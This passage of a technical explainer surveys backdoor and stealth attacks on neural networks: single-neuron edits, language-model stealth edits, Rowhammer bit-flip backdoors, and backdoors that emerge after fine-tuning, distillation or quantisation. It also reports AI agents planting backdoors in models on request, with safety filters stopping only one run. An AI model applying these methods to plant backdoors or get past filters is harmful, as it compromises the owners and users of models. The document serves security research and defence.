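The third theorem also assumes that the validation examples are drawn at random from a distribution without dense clusters. This assumption is demanding in high dimensions. A constant C, which is 100 in the table, limits how concentrated the data can be. If half the examples lay within half the radius of the ball that contains them, C would have to be at least 2¹⁹⁹. Trained classifiers tend to group the latent representations of each class together, so the table's figures may not apply to them.

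### Twenty attacks on an image classifier

Tyukin and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet with 87.56 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The added neuron took the 128-number latent representation as input. The validation set was 1,000 training images that the attacker didn't use, and each trigger started from a darkened test image. Of 20 attacks, 13 succeeded, with the neuron outputting zero for every validation image. The other seven failed because at least one validation image produced a non-zero output. This is a strict test, since a small non-zero output may leave the predicted class unchanged. With only 20 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 43 to 82 percent.

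This success rate is higher than the theorems can guarantee. On average, only about nine of the 128 numbers were non-zero per image, so the space available to the attacker had far fewer than 128 dimensions. With the experiment's settings (γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.5), the first theorem would guarantee a success rate above 99.9 percent in 128 dimensions but would give no guarantee in nine, even with a perfect search.

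Adding a neuron changes the network's structure, which an owner could notice by counting neurons. The attacker can instead overwrite a neuron that hardly affects the network's output. Tyukin and colleagues removed each of the 128 neurons in one layer of the ResNet, one at a time. For 85 of them, removal had no effect on validation performance. For the others, it changed fewer than 3 percent of the answers. The replacement neuron must also stay inactive on ordinary inputs.

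They tried the complete replacement on networks trained on MNIST. All 20 attacks succeeded when they added a neuron, and 17 of 20 when they overwrote one. When they restricted the attack to fewer latent dimensions, successes fell to 10 and 8. Moving the triggers twice as far out, from δ = 1/3 to δ = 2/3, restored them to 20 and 17, as the theory suggests.

The triggers for CIFAR-10 looked much like the images they came from, while the MNIST triggers were visibly different. In 14 of the 20 MNIST cases, the unaltered network gave the trigger the same label as the original image. In those cases the edited weights caused the wrong answer, whereas in an evasion attack the altered image alone would have caused it. But the attacker still has to submit the trigger. The attacks by Liao and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues lower accuracy more, but they change the answer on an existing input that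 the attacker doesn't need to control.

Tyukin and colleagues recommend removing unneeded neurons and replacing wide layers with narrower ones before releasing a model. This gives an attacker fewer places to hide a neuron and fewer dimensions in which to isolate a trigger. Narrowing a layer reduces the opportunity but does not eliminate it. In the team's tests, removing the least-used neuron from a 400-neuron layer had no effect on the validation set in over 90 percent of networks, compared with over 60 percent for a ten-neuron layer.

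### Edits to models that write text

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, so each token can be treated as a class. The model's decision boundary is where the most probable next token changes from one to another. Prompts are discrete, but their latent representations are vectors in a continuous space, where the boundary is a surface. Each token the model generates becomes part of the input for the next, so moving the boundary at the start of a reply can change everything after it.

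In *Stealth edits to large language models*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) adapted the single-neuron attack to language models. They overwrite a little-used neuron so that it responds to the latent representation at the end of one chosen prompt. The neuron's output then pushes the model toward a chosen reply. The same method can correct a known false answer or plant a malicious one. It requires no training data and can often run on a laptop.

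The owner's question is whether other prompts will also set off the edit. The number of coordinates in the latent representation is a poor guide, because real prompts may occupy only a small part of that space. Sutton and colleagues use a measure called intrinsic dimension:

n = −1 − log₂ P(⟨x − y, y⟩ ≥ t),

where x and y are the latent representations of two randomly drawn prompts and t is a threshold. The probability P is high when random prompts tend to have similar latent representations, and n is then low. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, with t = 0, the formula gives exactly d. This follows from the same argument about smaller balls as the 2020 bound.

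Their main theorem states that a random prompt sets off the edit with a probability of at most

2^(−(1 + n)/2).

This is about one in 1,450 if n is 20, and about one in 1.5 million if n is 40. The exponent is divided by two because any two prompts that set off the same edit must resemble each other. If one random prompt sets it off with probability q, two independent prompts both do so with probability q². That can't exceed the chance that two random prompts are that similar, which is 2^(−(1 + n)) when t matches the neuron's sensitivity. In the experiments, t was about −0.02.

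The bound holds for any trigger, but n depends on which prompts the owner tests. If the prompts are all about the same subject, n may be low and the bound weak. A low n doesn't prove that other prompts will set off the edit, since the bound is only an upper limit on how often this can happen.

A second theorem reverses the roles, so that the test prompt is fixed and the attacker draws the trigger at random. The attacker can create such a trigger by adding random typing errors to a prompt or putting an unrelated Wikipedia sentence in front of it. These triggers are also less likely to appear in anyone's tests. The same formula applies, but n now describes the variety of possible triggers.

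Sutton and colleagues tested their edits on Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4B. For each model, they made up to 1,000 separate corrections from each of two sets of factual prompts. In the middle and later layers, almost no other prompt in the data activated the new neuron. Edits in the early layers succeeded less often, and intrinsic dimension was lower there. Intrinsic dimension was highest about halfway through the models, but usually far below the number of coordinates.

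The theorems cover the new neuron but not the loss of the old one. Even if no other prompt activates the edit, losing the old neuron can slightly change the model's text. Sutton and colleagues attribute most of the small change they measured in later layers to this loss. An owner who compares the edited model's exact probabilities with the original's could therefore detect an edit without finding the trigger.

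### AI agents that edit weights

The methods so far require someone who understands the target model well enough to design the edit. In November 2026, two research groups tested whether AI systems could design such edits from a plain-language request. Both groups wanted backdoors, which must move the boundary for every input with the trigger, whereas a stealth attack needs to move it for only one input.

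In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) gave five language models the weights of three classifiers. The models could not run the classifiers, compute gradients or see any task data. Only GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three.

| Classifier edited by GPT-6 Astra | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 94.99% → 94.99% | 100% | 6 |
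| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91.96% → 90.53% | 100% | 83,407 (0.75%) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, news topics | 94.79% → 94.50% | 100% | 119,300 (0.02%) |

This backdoor lowers ResNet-18's test score slightly, by 143 correct answers in 10,000. Fine-tuning the same network on poisoned data lowered accuracy by almost as much, to 90.67 percent, and reached a success rate of only 94.58 percent.

All five models planted the backdoor in the digit classifier, and four did so in ResNet-18. Changing fewer weights did not make an edit less noticeable. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash changed 29,769 weights in ResNet-18, about a third as many as GPT-6 Astra, but accuracy fell to 69.47 percent. Wang and colleagues lack complete records of how many attempts each model made, so the results show that such edits are possible but not how reliably a new request would succeed.

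In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents more help and harder targets. The agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, could run the target models a limited number of times, use a small set of sample images and receive scores for proposed edits, but could not use gradients or training. The targets were vision-language models, which take in an image and a text prompt and reply in text. Three screen images for unsafe content, and the attacker wanted them to pass any image with the trigger as safe. The other two read text in images, and the attacker wanted them to return "1337" whatever the image said. The trigger was a faint pattern that changed no pixel value by more than 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

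| Result | Content moderation | Text recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 93–100% | 78–100% |
| Clean score before the edit (maximum 1) | About 0.5–0.8 | 0.53–0.96 |
| Largest change in clean score | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Share of weights changed | 0.0003–0.023% | 0.003–0.014% |
| Cost of using the agent | $10–29 | $10–21 |

The clean scores barely moved, but the moderation models weren't very accurate to begin with. On one benchmark, all three scored only about 0.5. The success rate counts only images that the edited model doesn't pass as safe without the trigger, so the models' ordinary mistakes don't inflate it.

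Scores could also stay the same if an edit corrected as many answers as it made wrong. Dabholkar and colleagues checked for this in four of the five target models by comparing the edited and original models' answers on sample images without the trigger. The answers matched on 97 to 100 percent of the images. The agents had used these images to design their edits, so disagreement on new images could be higher.

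The attacks were least reliable on tall, narrow images. The lowest success rate, 78 percent, came from a collection of shop receipts, nearly half of which were more than twice as tall as they were wide. Every failed attempt on the receipts still replaced the right answer with a garbled version of "1337". The moderation backdoors worked at least 95 percent of the time under moderation rules that the agents hadn't seen.

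The safety filter for Mythos 5.2 ended one of the moderation runs early, but the filters stopped none of the others. The successful moderation runs took between 1 and 2.5 hours. A separate agent later flagged every edited model by inspecting its weights, without a trusted copy for comparison.

### Who can change the weights

All of these attacks need write access to the model. Someone who can only query a hosted model doesn't have it, and Wang and colleagues state that they don't assume an attacker could gain it through queries. A public model hub offers a way around this limit. Dabholkar and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads a legitimate model, edits the copy and republishes it, perhaps under a name that people could mistake for the original. This requires no break-in, but the attacker has to persuade others to use the altered copy.

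An insider or intruder can edit a model that is already in use. Liao and colleagues add that the two could work together, and Sutton and colleagues note that malware could make the edit without a person present. In these cases, the owner may still have an earlier copy of the model for comparison.

A contractor or cloud service that trains the model can edit the weights before the owner receives it. Liao and colleagues point out that such a provider knows the training data and the algorithm as well as the weights. The customer typically keeps the test data but may lack the money or computing power to retrain the model as a check. A stealth attack suits this situation because its guarantee doesn't require the attacker to know the customer's tests.

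Write access alone is often not enough. To use a backdoor in a moderation model, the attacker also has to upload images that contain the trigger, which is easy on a public website. If a model reads only a company's internal documents, the attacker needs a way to get the trigger into one of them. Changing the model's answer on an existing input avoids this step, but the attacker must know that input in advance.

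The studies in this section describe experiments that researchers ran on their own copies of models, not real incidents. They show what someone with write access can do, but not how often anyone has done it. Counting known incidents would not reveal that either, because a successful edit may produce only one strange answer. Sutton and colleagues warn that people could mistake such an answer for an ordinary hallucination, a false statement that a language model makes without any attack, and never suspect that someone had changed the weights.

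## Flipping bits in the memory that holds the weights

An attacker without permission to write to a model can sometimes change its weights by causing electrical faults in the memory that holds them while the model runs. These faults are hard to control and usually change only a few bits, so a hidden attack depends on finding the right bits to flip.

### How one bit can double a weight

Many models store each weight as a 32-bit number. One bit gives the sign, eight give an exponent and 23 give a fraction. Together they represent

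weight = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction).

Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) use the weight 0.75 as an example in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*. The weight's exponent bits are 01111110, binary for 126, and its fraction is 0.5, so it equals 2⁻¹ × 1.5. Flipping the last exponent bit to 1 raises the exponent to 127 and the weight to 2⁰ × 1.5, or 1.5. Flipping other bits has very different effects.

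| Bit that changes | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.75 |
| Second bit of the fraction | 0.875 |
| Lowest bit of the exponent | 1.5 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | About 2.55 × 10³⁸ |

In general, changing an exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^p, where p is the bit's place value (1, 2, 4, ..., 128). Changing a fraction bit from 0 to 1 multiplies it by at most 1.5. Flipping a fraction bit therefore changes the weight too little for most attacks, while setting the highest exponent bit makes the weight so large that it overwhelms all the other weights.

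That kind of damage is easy to notice. GPUHammer, an attack on the memory of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most large models), ruined a model with a single change to a weight's exponent. Tom's Hardware's *New Rowhammer attack silently corrupts AI models on GDDR6 Nvidia cards* reports that accuracy fell from 80 percent to 0.1 percent. To stay hidden, an attack needs to flip a bit with a more moderate effect.

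### Rowhammer

Dynamic memory (DRAM) stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell and arranges the cells in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory has to refresh it many times a second. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses one row repeatedly, which can change the charge in neighbouring rows enough to flip some of their bits before the next refresh. The program never writes to the neighbouring rows, so the usual limits on where a program may write don't stop the attack.

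Only some memory cells are weak enough to flip, and their number varies widely between memory modules. Li and colleagues found 22,918 such cells on two machines, about half of which flipped from 0 to 1 and half from 1 to 0. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, found almost 5.5 million on theirs. The attacker has to get the target bit into a cell that flips in the right direction. This becomes much harder when the attack needs several particular bits at once, and earlier backdoor attacks of this kind needed about ten to a hundred.

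Memory makers responded with circuits that refresh a row when its neighbours are accessed suspiciously often, but researchers have repeatedly found access patterns that evade these circuits. Guo and colleagues note that the first attack on DDR5, the current generation of ordinary computer memory, worked on only one of ten modules, but that a later attack produced bit flips reliably.

### OneFlip's choice of weight

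OneFlip, the attack by Li and colleagues, plants a backdoor with one flipped bit. It changes a weight in the network's last layer, where each weight connects one neuron's output to the score of one class. If that neuron outputs a and the flip raises the weight from w to w′, the class's score rises by

(w′ − w) × a.

When a bit flip raises the weight from 0.75 to 1.5, it adds 0.075 to the target class's score if the neuron's output is 0.1. The model's answer for an ordinary image with that output changes only if the target class was already within 0.075 of winning. If a trigger raises the neuron's output to 10, the same flip adds 7.5. As with the tilted boundary discussed earlier, the change is large in a direction where ordinary inputs hardly vary.

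The attacker looks for positive weights in which the highest exponent bit is 0 and exactly one of the other seven is also 0. Flipping that lower bit to 1 raises the exponent to 127, so the new weight lies between 1 and 2. Weights from 0.5 to 1 and from 0.25 to 0.5 qualify, for example, but those from 0.125 to 0.25 don't, because two of their seven lower exponent bits are 0. Since trained weights usually lie between −1 and 1, the new weight tends to be clearly larger than the weights on the neuron's other connections. The difference in size matters because the trigger also raises the neuron's contribution to every other class.

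Suitable weights are common. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, 789 of the last layer's 5,120 weights fitted the pattern, including at least 69 for each class. The attacker tests each flip on a copy of the model using 1,024 clean images and rejects any that lowers accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points, so a flip can cause a net loss of at most one image.

The attacker then designs the trigger to suit the weight. A program adjusts a pattern and a mask, which controls how strongly the pattern covers each part of the image, until the chosen neuron responds strongly. A penalty on the mask keeps the trigger faint. Earlier attacks mostly fixed the trigger first and then looked for bits that would make it work, but flipping only one bit gives too few options for that. The attacker keeps only the combinations of weight and trigger that succeed on all the clean images when the trigger is added.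 The attacker does all of this on their own machine before trying to flip the bit in the victim's memory.

### One flip on four data sets

Li and colleagues tested OneFlip on three networks they had trained and on a public vision transformer for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table includes the trigger's success rate on an unaltered network.

| Data set and network | Accuracy before | Average loss (points) | Success with flip and trigger | Success with trigger alone |
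|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.45% | 0.01 | 99.96% | 14.26% |
| German traffic signs, VGG-16 | 90.85% | 0.16 | 99.35% | 4.57% |
| CIFAR-100, PreAct-ResNet-18 | 74.96% | 0.05 | 99.93% | 1.36% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B-16 | 81.07% | 0.003 | 99.33% | 0.65% |

Li and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 99.6 percent and an average accuracy loss of 0.06 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the average loss was one image in a test set of 10,000. The flip alone did no better than the trigger alone, with success rates from 0.11 to 10.24 percent. The highest rate is close to the 10 percent of CIFAR-10 images in each class.

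In an example released with the paper, flipping one bit multiplied a weight by 16, from about 0.107 to 1.707. Li and colleagues report that accuracy fell only from 86.43 to 86.40 percent, a net loss of three correctly classified images, and that every image with the trigger received the attacker's label.

The accuracy figures are slightly biased in the attack's favor because the released CIFAR-10 code takes the attacker's clean images from the same test set it later uses to measure accuracy. The figures also give only the net loss in correct answers, so more individual answers may have changed. The success rates assume the right bit has already flipped and don't include the chance of causing that flip on a particular machine, although Li and colleagues did reproduce targeted flips on DDR3 and DDR4 memory.

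### Scanning, retraining and filtering

Many backdoor detectors check a model for a suspicious trigger before the owner deploys it. Li and colleagues argue that OneFlip escapes them because the attacker flips the bit after deployment, while the model is running. The owner could repeat the check during use, but the attacker could flip the bit between two checks.

Retraining was more effective. Li and colleagues trained each clean network for five more passes through its data, so that the attacker no longer knew the exact weights. They also let the attacker try other exponent bits in the same weight. Average success fell to between 1.4 and 13.3 percent, close to what the trigger achieved on its own. The best combination on each network still succeeded at least 98.9 percent of the time, which Li and colleagues treat as a continuing threat. But to find that combination, the attacker needs either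 a copy of the new weights or many attempts and a way to see the results.

The OneFlip paper concedes that a filter for suspicious inputs may also hinder its attack, since every attack requires someone to submit the trigger. It suggests that attackers could borrow less visible triggers from other backdoor methods. However, OneFlip's trigger must produce a strong response in one specific neuron, so a fainter trigger might not work as well. In the paper's own tests, a stronger penalty on visibility reduced the neuron's response.

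### Compressed models

Compressed models often store their weights as small whole numbers. An 8-bit weight is a whole number from −128 to 127, which the program multiplies by a scale factor. Flipping a bit adds or subtracts a fixed power of two, so flipping the second-highest bit of 20 adds 64 and gives 84. No flip can produce an enormous value, so a compressed model is harder to wreck with one fault, and attackers have usually needed more flips to control it.

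Li, Luo and Zeng (2025) show in *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* that flipping one bit can be enough to plant a backdoor. They tested their attack, SOLEFLIP, on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet with several kinds of network. The attack's success rate averaged 98.9 percent, and the average loss of accuracy was 0.0 percentage points. Because the loss is rounded, it could include an average of up to five more misclassified images in 10,000.

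The supplement to *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* reports a detection test on networks that already had the flipped bit. Neural Cleanse, a standard detector, reconstructs a possible trigger for each class and looks for one that stands out. In each of three data sets, the reconstructed triggers for the target class looked like those for five untouched classes. This result is better evidence than an argument about timing, though it covers only one detector and relies on visual comparison.

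### Changing a language model's answer to one question

OneFlip and SOLEFLIP need a trigger in the input. In TFL, Guo and colleagues instead change a language model's answers to chosen questions that any user might ask. In their main test, they tried to make the model give a false name for the first president of the United States and call Chimborazo the world's highest mountain.

Their program searches for one bit at a time. It first lists the 100 flips predicted to have the largest effect on the probability of the false answer, leaving out any that would push a weight outside its layer's existing range. It then re-ranks them by how much they raise that probability and how much they harm the model's performance on unrelated text or exam questions. It applies the best flip and repeats the search. It stops when the model gives both false answers or after 50 flips. For each target, the search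 also uses two similar questions whose answers should stay the same.

The attack worked on all three models tested, with 3 to 14 bit flips in the last layer. The table shows scores for the versions with 8-bit weights. For comparison, the last column gives the factual score after PrisonBreak, an attack that uses 50 flips to weaken a model's safety training and does not target particular answers.

| Model | Flips | Reading (DROP) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Facts (TriviaQA) | Facts after PrisonBreak |
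|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.71 |

Guo and colleagues describe the effect on unrelated questions as almost none or minor, but their comparison can't establish this because it gives no scores for the unaltered models. The factual scores suggest a substantial loss, since all three models did 19 to 25 points better after a different attack that flipped many more bits. Part of the gap may come from differences in how the scores were obtained, but Qwen's other results also suggest a loss. It scored 0.62 on TriviaQA after an attack on the mountain question alone and 0.48 after an attack on both questions.

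The size of the loss is uncertain because some of the paper's figures disagree. For the same seven-flip attack on the DeepSeek model, one table gives a TriviaQA score of 0.62 and another gives about 0.52. TFL shows that a few flips can replace chosen answers without severely damaging a language model, but its evidence that test scores stay the same is much weaker than OneFlip's.

The attack needs more flips when the model initially gives the false answer a lower probability. Before the attack, Qwen gave the tokens of "William Henry Harrison", a real president, a geometric mean probability of about 1 in 1,800 as the answer to the president question. One flip was enough to produce that answer. For "Sakiko", an unrelated first name, the probability was about 1 in 5 million, and the attack took eight flips. Replacing both correct answers with unrelated names took 32 flips and lowered the mathematics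 score to 0.60, compared with 0.81 when the false answers were plausible. Producing a false answer far from the decision boundary therefore does more damage to the rest of the model, and a user would also find such an answer suspicious.

An attacker can also reduce the number of flips needed by preparing the model in advance. Li and colleagues describe TBA, in which the attacker interferes with training to bring the boundary close to one chosen input. A single flip in the finished model then moves the boundary past that input. The attacker needs access to both the training process and the machine that later runs the model.

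### What the attacker has to know and control

All these attacks assume that the attacker has the model's weights, because finding a useful bit to flip depends on their exact values. Keeping a model private therefore gives a company some protection, but a company that runs an unmodified public model lacks this protection because the attacker can download the same file and prepare the attack in advance.

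The attacker also needs to run a program on the same physical machine, with access to memory that shares vulnerable rows with the model. This is difficult on a company's own server but more plausible in a data centre that rents one machine to several customers. According to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*, cloud services with shared GPUs are the most exposed, and home and office users are less exposed.

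In the OneFlip paper, Li and colleagues judge the practical risk to be low because both conditions are hard to meet. But *AI Security Threat OneFlip Could Make Medical Devices, Self-Driving Cars Vulnerable* (Johnivan, 2025) reports that co-author Qiang Zeng considers the attack feasible for someone with moderate resources and a high level of technical skill. Johnivan wrote in August 2025 that the method had not yet appeared in real attacks. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no attacks have happened, because the fault changes only the copy in memory, and reloading the model from an intact file restores the original weight and erases the evidence.

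### Error-correcting memory

The standard protection against memory faults is an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores a few extra bits with each block of data. The usual kind can repair one flipped bit in a block, and can detect two but not repair them. It is well suited to stopping OneFlip and SOLEFLIP, whose main advantage is that they need only one flip. Nvidia recommends turning on ECC as the main defence against Rowhammer on its GPUs. On workstation cards, ECC takes up 6.25 percent of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10 percent. Several cloud providers leave it off by default.

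Researchers had already defeated error correction in ordinary computer memory. Attacks had not defeated it on GPUs until 2026, because they caused too few flips for two or three to fall in the same block. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) disturbed GPU memory much more intensively. With error correction off, it caused between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia workstation cards, compared with at most 758 in earlier work.

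They then turned error correction on for one card, an RTX A6000, and tested four sections of its memory. They recorded 94 errors that the code detected but couldn't correct, about one per hour of the attack. In one further case, three bits flipped in the same block. The code treated the three flips as a single error and changed a fourth bit that had been correct, so the card kept running with corrupted data and reported no error.

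Even the detected errors were useful to an attacker, because the card takes about 10 milliseconds to shut down its running programs after such an error, and programs can use the corrupted data in the meantime. Lin and colleagues used both kinds of error to corrupt the tables that control which memory a program may access, then took full control of the host computer. The version that relied on detected errors worked only when a common hardware protection was off, as it often is by default. Finding suitable errors took about four days, and the final attack took less than two minutes.

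GPUThor took control of the computer without flipping a bit in a model's weights. Flipping weight bits would still be difficult with error correction on. A block on this card holds 16 bytes, or four 32-bit weights, so the attacker would need at least three flips among those four weights, plus a false repair, and the combined changes would have to leave ordinary answers unchanged. Two flips would not be enough, because the card would soon shut down. But an attacker who controls the computer can write any values they like to the weights, including the one-neuron edits of the previous section, without relying on a lucky fault.

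Lin and colleagues tested error correction on only one card, and they assumed in their takeover that the attacker was not sharing the GPU with other customers. They found no flips on the cards they tested that use HBM (the memory in most large data-centre AI chips) or GDDR6X, or on newer cards that use GDDR6. They expect better protection from stronger error-correcting codes and from hardware that counts accesses to each memory row.

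Error correction can also help detect an attack. Nvidia's cards count the errors they repair, and a sudden rise suggests that someone is disturbing the memory. Lin and colleagues warn that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. A silent triple flip doesn't trigger the card's procedure for retiring damaged rows, so an administrator who watches only for retired rows would miss it.

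## Changes that appear or persist when a model is reused

An attacker who supplies a model doesn't need access to the machine that later runs it if the new owner's processing will move the boundary. Owners commonly process a model in three ways. Fine-tuning continues its training on new data, often for a new task. Distillation trains a new model (the student) to imitate the answers of an existing one (the teacher). Quantisation rounds a model's weights so that each takes fewer bits to store.

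Each of these steps produces different weights and therefore a different boundary, so a test of the original model measures only the old one. If fine-tuning also adds new classes, nobody can properly test the new decisions until fine-tuning is finished.

### A backdoor that fine-tuning brings out

*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that plants backdoors in vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a latent representation that other people build on. The victim fine-tunes every layer on clean images that the attacker can't alter. The attacker has to guess the kind of task and one of its classes, and collect some similar images. In the main example, the encoder is a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and the victim wants to sort satellite and aerial photographs into 45 kinds of scene (the RESISC data set). The attacker wants the victim's model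 to label every photograph with the trigger "parking lot".

The attack has three stages:

1. Design the trigger. The attacker fine-tunes several copies of the clean encoder to imitate what the victim might do. A program then adjusts a faint pattern, changing no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, until it makes these copies answer "parking lot" but has no such effect on the original encoder.
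2. Poison the encoder. The attacker trains it on correctly labelled aerial photographs and adds the trigger and the label "parking lot" to 5 percent of them. Penalties keep its weights, and its answers on ImageNet, close to the original's.
3. Hide the backdoor. The attacker trains the encoder again with the penalty max(0, 2 + z_target − z_other). Here z_target is the score for "parking lot" on a photograph with the trigger, and z_other is the highest score of any other class. The penalty reaches zero once another class leads by 2.

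The third stage moves photographs with the trigger back across the boundary, but it does not necessarily erase what the encoder learned in the second stage. In a test on house numbers, leaving out the penalty lowered the success rate after fine-tuning only from 59 to 52 percent.

| Encoder and new task | Accuracy on original task at release | Attack success at release | Accuracy on new task after fine-tuning | Attack success after fine-tuning |
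|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 92.56% | 7.24% | 97.37% | 54.10% |
| ResNet-50, aerial photographs | 75.58% | 0.01% | 92.87% | 87.05% |
| CLIP, aerial photographs | 85.64% | 6.11% | 95.10% | 60.41% |
| ResNet-50, tumours in tissue images | 75.74% | 57.63% | 99.15% | 97.78% |
| CLIP, tumours in tissue images | 85.80% | 12.90% | 99.27% | 73.30% |

These success rates include images that already belong to the target class. With only two classes, as in the tumour task, even a trigger with no effect would score about 50 percent, so the last figure overstates how well the trigger works.

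The 0.01 percent for ResNet-50 is also weak evidence that the released encoder looks clean, because at that point it labelled only 2.09 percent of the aerial photographs correctly, about the rate expected from random guessing among 45 classes. It had no working boundary around "parking lot" to test. A model repository could still find a small sign of the attack by testing the encoder on its original task, where the hidden ResNet-18 scored about 2.4 points below the original network's published accuracy.

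### Why the backdoor comes back, and when it doesn't

Jin and colleagues suggest that the backdoor survives because the encoder learns it together with the real task, so both rely on the same features. Fine-tuning would then strengthen those features instead of overwriting them. Consistent with this, they found that encoders with higher accuracy on the new task during poisoning tended to have higher attack success after fine-tuning (a correlation of 0.54), but they say they have not established the mechanism.

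Part of the effect could be ordinary evasion, since the attacker designs the trigger to fool models fine-tuned from a clean encoder. The paper doesn't report how often the trigger fools a victim's model that started from an unaltered encoder, so it's unclear how much the poisoning adds. One experiment suggests that the poisoning matters, because the success rate fell from 99.65 percent to zero when the victim's data included clean, correctly labelled copies of every image the attacker poisoned.

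The attack's success also depends on how closely the attacker's images resemble the victim's. Jin and colleagues measured this with a stricter success rate that counts only answers changed by the trigger. When the attacker used RESISC and the victim used UC Merced, another collection of aerial photographs, the attack on ResNet-50 still succeeded 87.46 percent of the time. An attack designed on photographs of house numbers succeeded 45.22 percent of the time when the victim fine-tuned on such photographs, but only 0.04 percent of the time when the victim used handwritten digits. Both datasets had the same ten classes, and the model classified the handwritten digits with 99.39 percent accuracy.

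Having far more data than the attacker didn't protect the victim. The attack's success rate was 55.29 percent when the victim had about 201 times as many images as the attacker, and 51.79 percent when the victim had about eight times as many.

A test for this backdoor has to be run after fine-tuning, on images from the new task with the trigger added. The owner doesn't know the trigger, and programs that try to reconstruct it had mixed results. Neural Cleanse flagged none of the five hidden ResNet-50 encoders. It flagged one of the five fine-tuned models, but suspected the wrong classes for that one. CLIP-Inspector, a detector built for CLIP, flagged all five CLIP models, and its repair cut the attack's success rate to 2.15 percent.

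Further training can also undo a repair. Removing little-used parts of the fine-tuned ResNet-50 lowered attack success to 20 percent, but it also lowered accuracy to 62 percent. When Jin and colleagues trained the model again to recover its accuracy, attack success rose to 48 percent. An owner who repairs a model therefore needs to test it for the attack again after any later training.

### Clean images that carry a backdoor to a new model

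Distillation usually removes a backdoor. The student is trained only on the teacher's outputs for clean images, and if none of these images contains the trigger, the outputs don't show the planted behaviour. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this for four well-known attacks on ImageNet classifiers. The attacks' success rates were between 96 and 99.98 percent in the teachers and below 1 percent in the students.

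Their own attack uses a pattern that is already common in clean images. The attacker, who controls the teacher's training, first chooses which part of each image to examine. In the "spatial" version this is a small patch in the bottom right corner, and in the "frequency" version it is the broad, gradual variation in brightness and colour across the image. A program extracts this part, φ(x), from a sample of training images and looks for a typical example p* with many others close to it. The hidden rule is

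R(x) = 1 if the distance from φ(x) to p* is less than t, and 0 otherwise.

The threshold t determines how many images meet the rule. About 5 percent did in the spatial version and 3 percent in the frequency version. The attacker gives all of these images the target label without changing their pixels. Unlike relabelling near the boundary, this method selects images by a shared pattern, regardless of how confidently a model would classify them. To use the backdoor later, the attacker copies p* into the corresponding part of any image.

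The student's owner then distils the teacher on clean images, a few percent of which happen to fit the rule. The teacher tends to give these images the target label, and the student learns to do the same. Lee and colleagues call such a backdoor "support-persistent" because the pattern lies within the support of the clean data, meaning the range of inputs that occur in it.

| Attack | Teacher's accuracy (ResNet-50) | Success in teacher | Student's accuracy (ResNet-18) | Success in student |
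|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.74% | – | 70.50% | – |
| BadNets (artificial trigger) | 76.46% | 99.11% | 70.97% | 0.11% |
| Spatial rule | 73.12% | 99.95% | 68.52% | 96.23% |
| Frequency rule | 74.62% | 100% | 70.08% | 96.65% |

The attack lowers the teacher's accuracy because some ordinary test images also satisfy the rule. If the teacher gives the target label to 5 percent of test images and would otherwise have classified 76.74 percent of those correctly, it should lose about 3.8 percentage points. It lost 3.6. The same calculation for the frequency rule predicts a loss of 2.3 points, and the measured loss was 2.1.

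These losses suggest counting how often the model predicts each class. A teacher that follows the spatial rule should give the target label to about 2,500 of 50,000 ImageNet test images, although only about 50 belong to that class. This excess would be visible even to someone who doesn't know the rule. Counting is best done before distillation, because the student may show a smaller excess. The student with the frequency rule lost only 0.4 points, so it probably applies the rule to fewer clean images.

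An attacker can also make the teacher harder to detect by relabelling fewer images. With 1 percent of images relabelled, the frequency version of the attack had a success rate of 99.68 percent in a ResNet-18 teacher, while the spatial version's was only 70.23 percent. The teacher's accuracy was 69.77 percent with the frequency version and 69.76 percent without the attack.

The attack can carry over to a student that doesn't share the teacher's original data or design. After distillation on COCO, a different collection of photographs, the attack still succeeded 100 percent of the time, though the student was less accurate. The attack's success rate fell to zero when the distillation data left out the target class, but this offers little protection when the student has to recognise that class.

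### Rounding as the trigger

Quantisation can move a boundary without further training. Suppose a supplier of the spam filter from the first section changes its threshold from 24 to 23.4. Spam scores are whole numbers, so the filter still gives the same answer on every possible email, and no test before rounding could find an error. But if the owner then rounds the weights to whole numbers, the threshold becomes 23, and the shop's newsletter, which scores 23, goes to the spam folder.

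Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, explain the general principle. Simple quantisation replaces a weight w with

ŵ = s × round(w/s),

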